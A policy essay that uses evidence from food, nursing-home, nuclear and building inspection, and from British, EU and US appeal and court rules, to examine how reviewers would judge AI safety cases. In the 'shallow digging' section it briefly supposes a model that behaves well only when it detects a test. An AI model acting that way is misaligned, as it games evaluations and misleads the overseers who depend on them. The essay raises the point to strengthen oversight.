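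These reports do not always get an outside review. Anthropic published another in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. METR has also tried assessing companies itself instead of reviewing their reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

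## Do different inspectors reach the same verdict?

Two inspectors can review the same kitchen or safety case and reach different conclusions. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) reviewed research on government officials and called inconsistent decisions endemic, from immigration cases to nuclear safety inspections. The most direct measurements come from restaurants and nursing homes, where researchers have had inspectors judge the same place separately.

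### Food inspectors in Seattle

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a trial at the public health department for Seattle and King County. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the department's food programme, randomly assigned half of the food inspectors to peer review, while the rest carried on as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer review group spent one day a week visiting businesses with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns conducting the inspections, scored violations of the health code separately, and then discussed their differences.

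Food inspectors who had seen identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that inspectors cited major items of the code differently even when they agreed on the food risks. Notice & Comment, a law blog, adds that inspectors differed about how large a risk was, and that the federal model food code is nearly 800 pages long.

The 60% is a share of inspections, and an inspection covers many items. Suppose a pair had to judge 20 major items and had only a 4.5% chance of disagreeing about each. They would disagree about at least one item in

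1 − 0.955²⁰ ≈ 60%

of inspections. A safety case also has many steps, so two reviewers might often disagree about a step and still reach the same overall verdict.

Ho also analysed more than 28,000 inspections that people in both groups did on their own. Peer review increased the violations they recorded by 17% to 19%, and seemed to make inspectors more consistent with one another. According to Stanford Lawyer, this happened because inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations began citing more. But inspectors still differed substantially.

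These inspectors had detailed rules to apply to things they could see. Evidence from nursing homes suggests that inspectors don't disagree more under a goal-setting regime, even though they have much less to guide them.

### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

In 1987, Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including requirements for a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) examines how inspectors applied them. The Braithwaites had expected such vague standards to be unreliable, and recall being rather embarrassed by the standards when speaking to American regulators.

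To test the standards, a senior nurse inspected each of about 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, without discussing the standards during the visit. Their total scores had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and this rose to 0.96 after they conferred. They gave the same rating for the homelike environment in 88% of homes before conferring and 94% afterwards.

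American inspectors had far more detailed rules. By 1986 there were over 500 federal standards, and most inspectors were checking more than a thousand rules once state law was included. The Braithwaites compared their results with three earlier American studies:

| Where | Homes | Who inspected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | About 50 | A government team and a nurse, together | Reliability of 0.93 for total scores |
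| Wisconsin | 20 | A state team, then a federal team about a month later | 8% of violations cited by both |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | A state team and an independent team, together | 58% of violations cited by both |
| Tennessee | 21 | Two state teams, with a day between visits | 25% of the rules cited by the first team also cited by the second |

In both the Wisconsin and Tennessee studies, the second team cited more violations than the first, so any problems the homes corrected between the two visits cannot explain much of the difference.

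A bigger problem is that the Australian and American figures measure different things. Suppose two inspectors check a home against the same 500 rules, and each cites five violations, none of which the other cites. They still agree about 490 of the 500 rules, or 98%. The American figures count only the violations, so inspectors look less consistent than they would if the figures also counted the rules both agreed the home had met.

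The Braithwaites partly answer this objection. Fewer than half of the homes met 12 of the 31 Australian standards, and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about passes. In the US state of Wisconsin, pairs of professionals who rated homes on only 11 criteria had a reliability of 0.78, but their ratings were almost unrelated to the number of violations that government inspectors had found.

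The Braithwaites admit that all the studies were small and had design flaws, and that their conclusion may be wrong. They also measured agreement only within each Australian state. They suspected serious inconsistency between states, based on inspections they had watched.

### Why broad standards worked

The Braithwaites observed more than 100 inspections in the two countries and concluded that the detailed American rules caused much of the inconsistency. Nobody could check a thousand rules in one visit. Inspectors forgot some and kept using the familiar ones. They often decided that a home had a problem and then looked for a rule to cite it under. One inspector might find one suitable rule, another might find three, and another might give up. The long list gave inspectors more discretion because they could choose which rules to apply.

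After a visit, an Australian team could go through all 31 standards. It listed the evidence for and against each one and noticed when it needed more. It then had to explain its ratings to the home's managers.

Detailed procedures also discouraged inspectors from following up what they noticed. One inspector in New York watched staff treat a bedsore and found that it was getting worse. Researchers counted this as an incorrect departure from the procedure, which called only for a check of the patient's chart. Managers could also learn from the procedures what to prepare. If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, for example, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number.

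The Australian standards required inspectors to ask what life was like for the residents. Two inspectors might never agree on what good food is, but they could agree on whether the residents liked it. An inspector in Chicago faced a rule that barred a man and a woman in adjoining rooms from sharing a toilet. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them. The inspector ignored the rule but warned the home that a colleague might enforce it. Under a standard about residents' welfare, both inspectors would probably have left the residents where they were.

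The Braithwaites also blamed random sampling, which is normally good scientific practice. American inspectors had to choose residents at random until 1990, and they often cheated. Some added a resident who seemed neglected, and others added one with many conditions so that they could complete several forms at once. Inspectors who followed the procedure could miss the worst cases in the home.

Broad standards will not always produce more agreement. Ho and Sherman cite evidence that rules can reduce differences between judges in criminal sentencing. Australia's standards also had support from government, industry, unions and consumer groups, and 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on them. Without that shared understanding, inspectors might have reached very different verdicts using the same 31 standards.

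### Does this carry over to catastrophic risk?

Parts of the Australian approach would suit safety cases for AI. A reviewing team could write down the evidence for and against each main claim and explain its conclusions to the developer. Predictable procedures would be a problem for AI too, because some developers would prepare their models for the tests if they knew exactly which ones an inspector would run.

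But a nursing home inspector can ask residents whether they feel safe and comfortable, and will often see the results of bad care. An AI inspector has to judge a catastrophe that has not happened, so there is no equivalent of the residents to ask. Australian inspectors could also ask themselves whether they would be happy for their mother to live in the home. AI experts disagree about how dangerous the technology is and have no shared idea of a safe model to judge by.

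The study's most worrying finding for catastrophic risk is that Australian inspectors could agree with each other and still miss problems. To check that residents controlled their own money, they asked staff how the system worked, looked at the documents, and asked residents and visitors about any problems. Different inspectors who did this reached the same answer. A full audit of the accounts might have found fraud, but the auditor would then have disagreed with the other inspectors. American inspectors systematically checked for mistakes with medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a kind of problem that the Australian inspectors consistently missed.

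The Braithwaites called this "shallow digging". It may be enough for judging whether a nursing home is generally pleasant, but the faults that cause catastrophes tend to be rare and hard to find. Two inspectors of AI systems who only checked that a developer's tests looked sensible might agree almost every time, yet both miss a model that behaved well only when it detected a test.

### The EPR's control systems

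Nuclear regulators in several countries assessed versions of the same reactor, the EPR, which the French company AREVA designed. Their assessments are useful to compare, although nobody planned them as an experiment.

In November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators announced that they had found broadly the same problem in the reactor's computerised control systems. The safety systems, which take over in an emergency, had too many complex connections to the systems that run the plant normally, so a fault could disable both (*Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, published by the French regulator, ASN, 2009). The same company had originally developed both technologies, so they might also contain the same software error (ONR, 2024).

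The three regulators then accepted different solutions. The British and Finnish reactors got a hardwired backup that uses no software. In Britain, the developers also reduced the reliability they claimed for the computer systems. The reactor at Flamanville in France had two computer platforms, one made for the nuclear industry and one conventional industrial system. The operator, EDF, copied some of the protection functions from the industrial platform to the nuclear one. ASN (2012) decided this was enough, while the British, Finnish and American regulators said they would continue their own analysis.

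The regulators agreed on the fault but not on what would be good enough to fix it. ONR attributes the difference to timing: the French design was further advanced when the regulators made their joint statement. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* described both the Finnish and the French reactors as at advanced stages of construction, and reported that the Finnish one was still expected to get a separate backup.

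MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), from a programme through which nuclear regulators share their assessments, attributes the differences partly to national rules on backups and on how to classify safety equipment, and partly to the preferences of customers and designers. Remedies can therefore differ for reasons other than disagreement between inspectors. In a goal-setting regime, the company proposes the solution, so two companies may satisfy equally strict regulators in different ways.

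Brookes-Mann (2017) notes in *UK Nuclear Safety Cases* that ONR objected to the complexity and lack of diversity of the control systems, even though the company's analysis put their risk of failure within the relevant numerical criteria. Brookes-Mann thinks ONR was generally more cautious than regulators in the countries the new reactors came from, because countries differ in what risk they tolerate and how they expect companies to justify it.

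It is also hard to say which remedy was safer. In 2009, before the designs were settled, the regulators promised that every solution would provide an equivalent high level of safety, but nobody could measure whether they did. MDEP's members agreed that simplicity was fundamental to a reliable safety system but acknowledged that it had no objective definition. They also warned that a backup does not always make a plant safer. Experience had shown that mistakes in maintenance and calibration were the main cause of faults affecting several systems at once, and an extra system needs more of this work.

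Even the agreement about the original fault is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regulators did not work separately. Their experts had been meeting since January 2008. According to World Nuclear News, Finland first raised the problem that December, Britain called it serious in April 2009, and France asked questions in October. ONR also took the backup in Finland's design as a sign that the cost of a backup was not disproportionate. This was sensible, but it means we should not count the British and Finnish decisions as two independent judgements.

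Different national verdicts can be expensive. In January 2024, the company building Hinkley Point C in Somerset said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, and had added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR could not identify all the changes, but believed only a small percentage concerned nuclear safety and its own regulation. It also believed the building modifications agreed during its design assessment added less than 5% to the concrete and steel. ONR was defending its own record, but it also pointed out that the company never argued that the cost of any change was grossly disproportionate. The backup was a substantial piece of work that needed extra space and cooling, and it took more effort than the developers expected.

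An AI developer could face similar differences. Regulators in three countries might all find a model's safeguards too weak but each accept a different way of strengthening them. Unlike a power station, a model can be available in all three countries on the same day, so the developer might have to adopt the strictest requirements everywhere or withhold the model from one country.

### England's Building Safety Regulator

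The Building Safety Regulator was set up after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. It regulates the design and construction of high-rise buildings in England that are at least 18 metres high or have at least seven storeys. Parry (2025) writes in *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings* that complaints about delays peaked in June 2025, when the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee held its inquiry.

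The committee reported in December 2025 that slow approvals were leaving residents waiting for repairs to dangerous cladding and increasing costs for leaseholders, according to The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (2025). The committee also found that the regulator's guidance was not clear enough, and recommended removing smaller works from its approval process.

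These problems could come from inconsistent inspectors, but they could also have other causes. If applicants don't know what a regulator wants, many will send in poor applications, and even a perfectly consistent regulator will reject them. A high rejection rate would not tell us much either. Suppose a regulator rejects 70% of applications. All its inspectors might be applying the same strict standard. Or each might be deciding at random, in which case two of them would still agree on

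0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of applications. To tell these apart, the regulator would have to give the same applications to two teams and compare their decisions.

The government has since transferred the regulator's functions from HSE to a new body, a change peers debated in December 2025 (Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025)). The government responded to the committee in February 2026. When the Lords debated the report in June, the peer who introduced it said the issues it had raised were "still very relevant" (Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026)). A new organisation may decide faster, but its inspectors will agree more often only if it clarifies what they should accept or trains them to apply the same standard.

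### Random disagreement and shared bias

The Braithwaites illustrate the difference between agreement and accuracy with a 13-inch ruler marked as 12 inches. Everyone who uses it gets the same wrong measurement. Inspectors can be wrong because their individual judgements scatter at random, or because something pushes all of them in the same direction.

Suppose inspectors score safety cases out of 100. On average, they score cases b points too high, and individual scores scatter around this average with a standard deviation of s. If n inspectors judge a case independently and we average their scores, the typical error is

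√(b² + s²/n).

If b and s are both 10, a single inspector's typical error is about 14 points. Four inspectors reduce it to about 11, but even 100 cannot get it below 10. Having two people assess each case mainly reduces the random part of the error. Comparing their scores does not reveal the shared part, which cancels out when we subtract one score from the other.

Inspectors in King County seem to have shared a bias. After the peer review trial, the county started to display a food safety rating at each restaurant. Ho and Elias report that inspectors then cited fewer critical violations, the ones most closely linked to illness. But independent contractors sent by the county, who recorded risks without giving the restaurants a report, found no appreciable improvement in kitchen safety. The ratings had apparently made inspectors more lenient. If all of them had become equally lenient, pairs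 of inspectors would have kept agreeing as often as before.

The study in New York and Massachusetts found a similar pattern. Four months after the first visits, both teams returned to see whether the homes had corrected the violations they had both found. The state inspectors thought 96% had been corrected, while the independent inspectors thought only 71% had. If the mistakes were random, each team would be too lenient about as often as it was too strict, and the totals would be closer. The gap suggests that at least one team tended to be too lenient or too strict, but we can't tell which team from these figures.

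Researchers found these biases by bringing in people from outside the inspectorate. Finding such outsiders is harder for frontier AI, because the few people who understand the models well may have worked at the same companies, read the same research and used the same tests. Replacing them with AI reviewers might not help, because copies of one model, like the 50 that Barrett and colleagues used, may all miss the same problems.

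### What an experiment on safety arguments would need

The studies in Seattle, Australia and the United States do not show how often two people would agree about the same safety case. Good data on inspectors of any kind are scarce. In 1995, the Braithwaites knew of almost no measurements of agreement between business inspectors outside nursing homes. Such studies are expensive and disrupt the inspected companies. Regulators also fear them, because a defence lawyer could use evidence of arbitrary decisions to attack the whole regime. In 2017, Ho and Sherman still found few rigorous studies of ways to improve officials' decisions.

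An experiment on safety cases could avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers could give identical copies of one case to several qualified reviewers. The reviewers would work separately and record their verdict, their reasons and any conditions they would attach. The reasons matter because two reviewers might reject a case for unrelated faults and want the developer to change different things.

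The researchers could also test for shared bias by planting a serious flaw in some copies. If half the reviewers noticed it, a second reviewer would probably be useful, but if nobody did, the reviewers would all agree and all be wrong. The experiment would also need sound cases to identify reviewers who reject everything. It could still only test for flaws that the researchers knew how to plant.

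## Who can appeal against a verdict, and to whom?

A company that disagrees with a safety regulator's decision would usually prefer a merits appeal, in which somebody else decides afresh whether the decision was right. The main alternative is judicial review, in which a court checks only whether the decision was lawful, rational and fairly made, so a judge may have to uphold a decision they would not have made.

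In Britain, companies have a merits appeal against some safety decisions, while the public generally has only judicial review. These are the main routes there and in the EU:

| Decision | Who can challenge it | Who decides | Is new evidence allowed? | Does the decision stand meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE refuses an offshore safety case | The company | A person appointed by a minister | Yes, at that person's discretion | Yes |
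| Prohibition notice | The company | Employment tribunal | Yes | Yes, unless the tribunal suspends it |
| Improvement notice | The company | Employment tribunal | Probably, under the same section of the 1974 Act | No |
| ONR refuses a nuclear licence or consent | The company | Senior ONR officials | Yes, but ONR must have broken its procedures | Yes, unless ONR suspends it |
| A British regulator accepts a safety case | Anyone with a sufficient interest | High Court, on judicial review | Rarely | Yes, unless the court suspends it |
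| European Commission decision on an AI model | Mainly the developer | EU courts | More freely for fines than for other decisions | Yes, unless the court suspends it |

### Offshore safety cases

Regulation 37 of the 2015 offshore rules, which HSE enforces, lists eleven kinds of decision that a company can appeal against. They include refusing a safety case or a revision to one, ordering a revision, suspending an accepted case, and finding that the company can no longer meet its legal duties. The company can also dispute HSE's findings of fact. The list does not include accepting a safety case, so a worker who thinks HSE has accepted the case for a dangerous platform cannot use this route.

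The appeal goes to the Secretary of State, who must appoint someone to decide it. Schedule 12 of the regulations, which ministers based largely on proposals from HSE, does not require this person to be a lawyer or an engineer. For oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State are jointly responsible for the original decision, so a minister who shares responsibility for a refusal also chooses who reviews it.

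If either side wants a hearing, there must be one. HSE has to send the company its written arguments at least 21 days beforehand, with a list of the documents it will rely on. Each side can call witnesses and cross-examine the other's, and the company normally speaks first and last. The appointed person can admit any evidence unless producing it would be against the public interest. If important new evidence emerges after the hearing, such as an expert's opinion on a matter of fact, both sides have 21 days to respond or ask to reopen the hearing.

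The regulations do not specify how much weight the appointed person should give HSE's opinion. But because the company can dispute the facts and bring its own experts, the appeal appears to be on the merits.

HSE's refusal stays in force during an appeal, so an operator with a new platform cannot start production while it appeals. This protects the workers if HSE was right to refuse, but it makes a mistaken refusal expensive for the operator.

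Hearings are private. The appointed person must give written reasons to the two sides, and to anyone else who appeared at the hearing and asked for them. Schedule 12 does not require anyone to publish those reasons, so outsiders would have trouble finding out how often companies have used regulation 37 or how the appointed person judged a disputed safety argument. Other companies and inspectors also cannot learn much from these decisions.

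### Chevron's stairways

An inspector who believes that an activity risks serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which bans the activity until the company has dealt with the danger. The company can appeal to an employment tribunal. The UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) settled what evidence the tribunal may use.

In April 2013, an HSE inspector and three specialist colleagues visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea that people mainly reached by helicopter. The inspectors thought corrosion had weakened the stairways and gratings leading to the helicopter deck so badly that someone could fall through. One of them tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. The lead inspector then served a prohibition notice.

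Chevron appealed in May, and in July it had the metalwork removed and tested. The expert's report, dated March 2014, found that everything passed the British Standard strength test except the panel the inspector had hit with the axe. Without that damage, the panel might well have passed too.

On the information that the inspector had or should have had, the tribunal would have upheld the notice with some changes. With the test results, it concluded that there had been no risk of serious injury, so it cancelled the notice. The inspector appealed and lost in the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court. But the English Court of Appeal had taken the opposite view in a 2015 case about the company Rotary Yorkshire. Lord Justice Laws reasoned that an inspector may be right to act on an apparent danger that later turns out not to exist. He thought a tribunal should consider only whether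 the notice was justified when the inspector served it.

In February 2018, almost five years after the inspection, the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Chevron. Lady Black held that the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. The tribunal must form its own view of the facts as they stood when the inspector served the notice, with due regard to the inspector's expertise, and it can use evidence that emerged later. She said cancelling a notice on new evidence is no criticism of the inspector, who often has to act quickly and without full information. Inspectors might even feel freer to serve notices, knowing that an appeal can correct a mistake.

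The inspector had argued that allowing later evidence would make appeals slow and costly. Lady Black replied that a company has only 21 days to appeal and good reason to act quickly, because the notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. Breaking the notice is a crime even if the tribunal later cancels it. She added that an inspector apparently cannot withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect immediately. If the tribunal could not consider later evidence, a company could remain bound by a notice about a danger that had never existed, and might have to make pointless repairs before it could restart work.

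An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice but not a prohibition notice, so an inspector who wants an activity to stop during the appeal needs to issue a prohibition notice.

### When no later test can settle the question

Chevron's tests measured almost exactly what the inspector had questioned, which was how much weight a steel grating would bear. Suppose a tribunal thinks there is a 50% chance that a grating is dangerously weak. A test always passes sound steel, but it also passes weak steel one time in 100. If the grating passes, the chance that it is weak falls to about 1%.

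Now suppose a tribunal thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI model is dangerous, meaning that it has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If a harmless model never causes one, then after a year without a catastrophe the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9) ≈ 9.9%.

The year has taught the tribunal almost nothing, and a developer whose model the regulator had refused would not have even this evidence.

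Some disputes about AI are more like the one about the stairways. If an inspector thought a model's safeguards failed to block a particular type of request, the developer could bring new test results to the appeal, but the tests would have to be of the version the inspector rejected. Developers change their models often, and a good result for a newer version would mainly be a reason to apply again.

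New evidence is also more likely to settle a case against the developer than for it. One successful attack can show that the safeguards are too weak, but many failed attacks cannot show that they will hold against everyone. If the evidence remains inconclusive, the tribunal has much the same documents and expert disagreement as the inspector had. The result may then depend on which side has the burden of proof and how much weight the tribunal gives to the inspector's judgement.

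### Nuclear licences and consents

Companies can take ONR's prohibition and improvement notices to an employment tribunal too. But ONR's *Decision Review and Appeals Process* (2023) offers only an internal review of decisions on licences and consents. The company has to show that ONR did not follow its own procedures or the Regulators' Code, which sets out how British regulators should treat businesses. Arguing that ONR misjudged the safety case is not enough.

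ONR encourages the company to start with informal talks, first with a director who had no part in the decision and then with the executive director of regulation. If these fail, the company can ask the Chief Nuclear Inspector for a formal review. It normally has to ask within 21 working days of the original decision, although ONR may allow more time if talks are continuing. The Chief Nuclear Inspector can bring in outside experts, should normally decide within 60 working days, and should publish the result with any necessary redactions. If the appeal fails, the company pays for the review.

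ONR warns that a company that wins may still get the same decision after ONR corrects the flaw in its process. ONR can suspend a decision during the review, but suspending a refusal does not give the company permission.

A company that is still unhappy can write to its Member of Parliament, ask the parliamentary ombudsman to look at the case, or seek judicial review. ONR lists no merits appeal to an outside body. A nuclear company can therefore get an independent hearing on the facts of a dispute over a rusty stairway, but apparently not on ONR's refusal to let it start a reactor. Judicial review of a refusal is also difficult because, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) explains, ONR has broad discretion over whether to grant a site licence and on what terms.

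Companies rarely use even the appeal routes they have. ONR acknowledged in its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) that they "don't often challenge" its decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) had blamed a reluctance to challenge and debate on how companies and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable". Companies may also worry about annoying a regulator that will judge their next application. ONR said it was looking for ways to reassure them that a challenge would not lead to unnecessary delay or "negative outcomes". The small number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that companies agree with ONR's decisions.

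The UK government plans a Nuclear Commission, but mainly to settle disagreements between regulators. In August 2026 it was still unclear how much of ONR's licensing work the commission would take over. *Fingleton Review Comment*, from the British think tank Policy Exchange, proposes something closer to a merits appeal. A tribunal chaired by a High Court judge would use cost-benefit analysis to settle, within weeks, disputes between ONR and the companies building power stations. This could work well for a dispute about an expensive ventilation system, but would be much less useful when the two sides disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, because the tribunal would need that probability for its calculation.

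### People who object to an acceptance

Only the companies that ONR regulates and those applying for a site licence can use its internal review. Everyone else has to go to their Member of Parliament, the ombudsman or the courts.

The campaign group Stop Sizewell C took ONR to court over the site licence ONR had granted in spring 2024 for a new nuclear power station in Suffolk. The group argued that ONR had acted unlawfully by leaving the sea defences out of the licence. ONR replied that it could forbid the station to start, or shut it down, if it was ever dissatisfied with the safety case for coastal flooding. According to ITV News' *Campaign group loses high court challenge over plans to build Sizewell C* (2024), Mrs Justice Lieven rejected the claim as "totally without merit".

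The station's lawyer told the court that the group "does not and could not" challenge ONR's expert assessment of the flood risk. So the court decided whether the law required ONR to include a sea-defence condition in the licence, and did not have to decide whether the defences would be strong enough. The group said afterwards that the defences still had no final design. In the Chevron case, by contrast, the company got a hearing on whether the metal was strong enough.

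Outsiders sometimes win on judicial review. Dennis Tipakalippa, a traditional owner from Australia's Tiwi Islands, successfully challenged the acceptance of an offshore drilling plan. But outsiders have to find a legal mistake, and they may not have the documents they need to do so. A company has its full safety case, and on British offshore installations the workers' safety representatives are entitled to a summary. Other people can make freedom of information requests, but regulators can withhold commercial and security information. An outsider who wants to speak at a regulation 37 appeal must send HSE a statement at least seven days before the hearing and get the appointed person's permission.

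Policy Exchange's proposals would widen the gap. Besides the new tribunal, it wants Parliament to grant planning consent for power stations through Acts that nobody could challenge by judicial review. The government's plan is milder. It would change the rules on claimants' legal costs to favour challenges "with merit". This might discourage weak challenges, but a group that has not seen the safety case will find it hard to know in advance whether its challenge is weak.

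### Decisions by the EU's AI Office

The AI Act (in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*) lets the EU's Court of Justice review every decision the European Commission takes under it, including those made through the AI Office.

The Court has its widest power over fines. It has "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase them under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For example, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If the Commission fined it €100 million, the Court could lower the fine to €20 million or raise it to €200 million, so appealing is risky.

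The Court has no such power over safety measures. If the Commission asked a developer to withdraw a model, the Court could annul an unlawful decision but could not choose different safeguards. A developer that was fined for ignoring the request might also end up arguing about the model's safety when it challenged the fine.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond. New procedural rules, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover both this response and access to the Commission's file. According to EUR-Lex, the developer must respond succinctly and in writing. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported that an earlier draft gave developers at least 14 days to respond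 and limited them to 50 pages. A safety argument about a frontier model could easily exceed that page limit.

Outsiders have a much weaker position. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office, and under the draft rules the Commission had to hear its views before closing a case started by its complaint. Members of the public do not have this right. Under the EU's treaties, someone challenging a decision addressed to another person usually has to show that it concerns them directly and individually, which is difficult if the danger is a catastrophe that threatens everybody. Often there is no decision to challenge, because developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

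### When the regulator has to persuade a judge first

In all these systems, the regulator acts first and the company can then object. Anthropic's draft bill for the United States would instead require the Commerce Department to go to a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the bill does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

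The order matters most while the case is going on. An offshore operator in Britain has to keep its platform shut during an appeal, so a slow court is a problem for the operator. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could presumably go on using or selling its model until the judge ruled, so delay would leave the public exposed to any risk from the model for longer.

A reasonable argument for going to a judge first is that a government might block a model to punish a company it dislikes, and the company could lose its lead over competitors before any appeal succeeded. Hashim thinks this fear shaped the bill, because the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. But a judge without technical staff would have to assess a disputed safety argument from scratch.

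Anthropic's draft bill would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes after critics attacked the draft. The order of events would matter much less if a judge could quickly block a model for a few weeks while hearing the case. The government would then need only enough evidence at the start to justify a short delay, and could make its full case later.

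## How closely do courts examine judgements about unmeasured risk?

On judicial review, judges rarely decide whether a risk was acceptable. They leave that judgement to the regulator, and it makes up most of the decision when nobody can measure the risk.

American courts have often dealt with judgements about unmeasured risk, partly because the US constitution limits how much Congress may leave officials to decide.

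### Can a law leave out the number?

Congress can let an agency work out the details of a law, but it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has used this rule to strike down legislation only twice, both times in 1935. A law that told an AI regulator only to block "unsafe" models would raise the question of whether that is enough guidance.

The best-known case on unquantified risk concerned benzene, an industrial chemical. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia, but OSHA had not found that exposure to 10 parts per million had ever caused the disease. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

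The Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Five justices voted against OSHA, but for different reasons. Four of them thought a safe workplace did not have to be free of risk. They read the statute as requiring OSHA to find that workplaces posed a "significant" risk before setting a limit, and OSHA had not done so.

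Three of the four added that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. They said a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. They did not want the requirement to become "a mathematical straitjacket". They also said OSHA could act without scientific certainty and make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

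"More likely than not" is hard to apply when people are unsure whether there is any danger at all. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI model is dangerous, meaning that it has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. The average yearly probability of a catastrophe is

0.2 × 1/100 = 1/500.

This is twice the probability in the petrol example, and many more people would die. But the model is probably harmless. A judge who averaged the two possibilities would find a significant risk, while one who asked whether the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would rule against the regulator. The justices did not have to choose between these approaches, because OSHA had not tried to show how likely the harm was.

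Justice Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote, thought this part of the statute was unconstitutional because Congress had given OSHA no guidance on how safe workplaces had to be. The four dissenters objected that the ruling made workers bear the risk of scientific uncertainty. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk.

Two decades later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Rehnquist's objection in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The Clean Air Act requires limits on air pollution that are "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. Scientists know of no harmless level for some pollutants, such as ozone, so the Environmental Protection Agency has to decide how much harm to allow. An appeals court had held that the agency needed a definite criterion for deciding this. The Supreme Court disagreed,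 saying it had never required a statute to specify how much harm is too much. It read "requisite" as meaning neither stricter nor weaker than necessary, and found that this gave the agency enough guidance.

The Court also said that Congress must give more guidance when it hands over more power. Congress need give almost no guidance on a minor definition, but must give substantial guidance on standards that affect the whole economy. A law on frontier AI would probably need to include a lot of guidance. *FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests that it would still not need a number, because the Court refused to require a numerical cap on the charges a regulator could collect from telecoms companies. That case was about money, but the challengers' argument was similar to Rehnquist's.

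The Benzene case and *Whitman* are compatible. Congress does not have to put a number in a statute, but a court may still read an ordinary word like "safe" as requiring a finding that the regulator cannot easily make. This problem is most serious when the government has the burden of proof, as OSHA did in the Benzene case and as the government would under Anthropic's draft bill.

American nuclear law has operated for decades without a numerical definition of adequate safety. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define the phrase. In 1985, the NRC adopted a rule allowing it to consider costs before ordering improvements to existing power stations. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v NRC* (1987) because it did not distinguish improvements needed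 for adequate protection from those that went further. The NRC had to order the first kind regardless of cost and could consider costs only for the second.

The court accepted that adequate protection would almost certainly not mean zero risk, and let the NRC set the level of protection. When the NRC rewrote the rule, campaigners complained that it still had not defined adequate protection. The same court ruled in 1989 that the NRC could decide case by case what was adequate. The judges therefore controlled whether the NRC could consider cost, but left it to decide how safe a reactor had to be. By contrast, cost is always part of the British ALARP test.

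### Predictions at the frontiers of science

When American judges review an agency's decision under a valid law, they apply the "arbitrary and capricious" test. They check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation for its decision.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld, without dissent, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume nuclear waste would release nothing harmful once it was permanently buried. No permanent burial site existed, and the Commission itself acknowledged that the assumption was uncertain. The Court held that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

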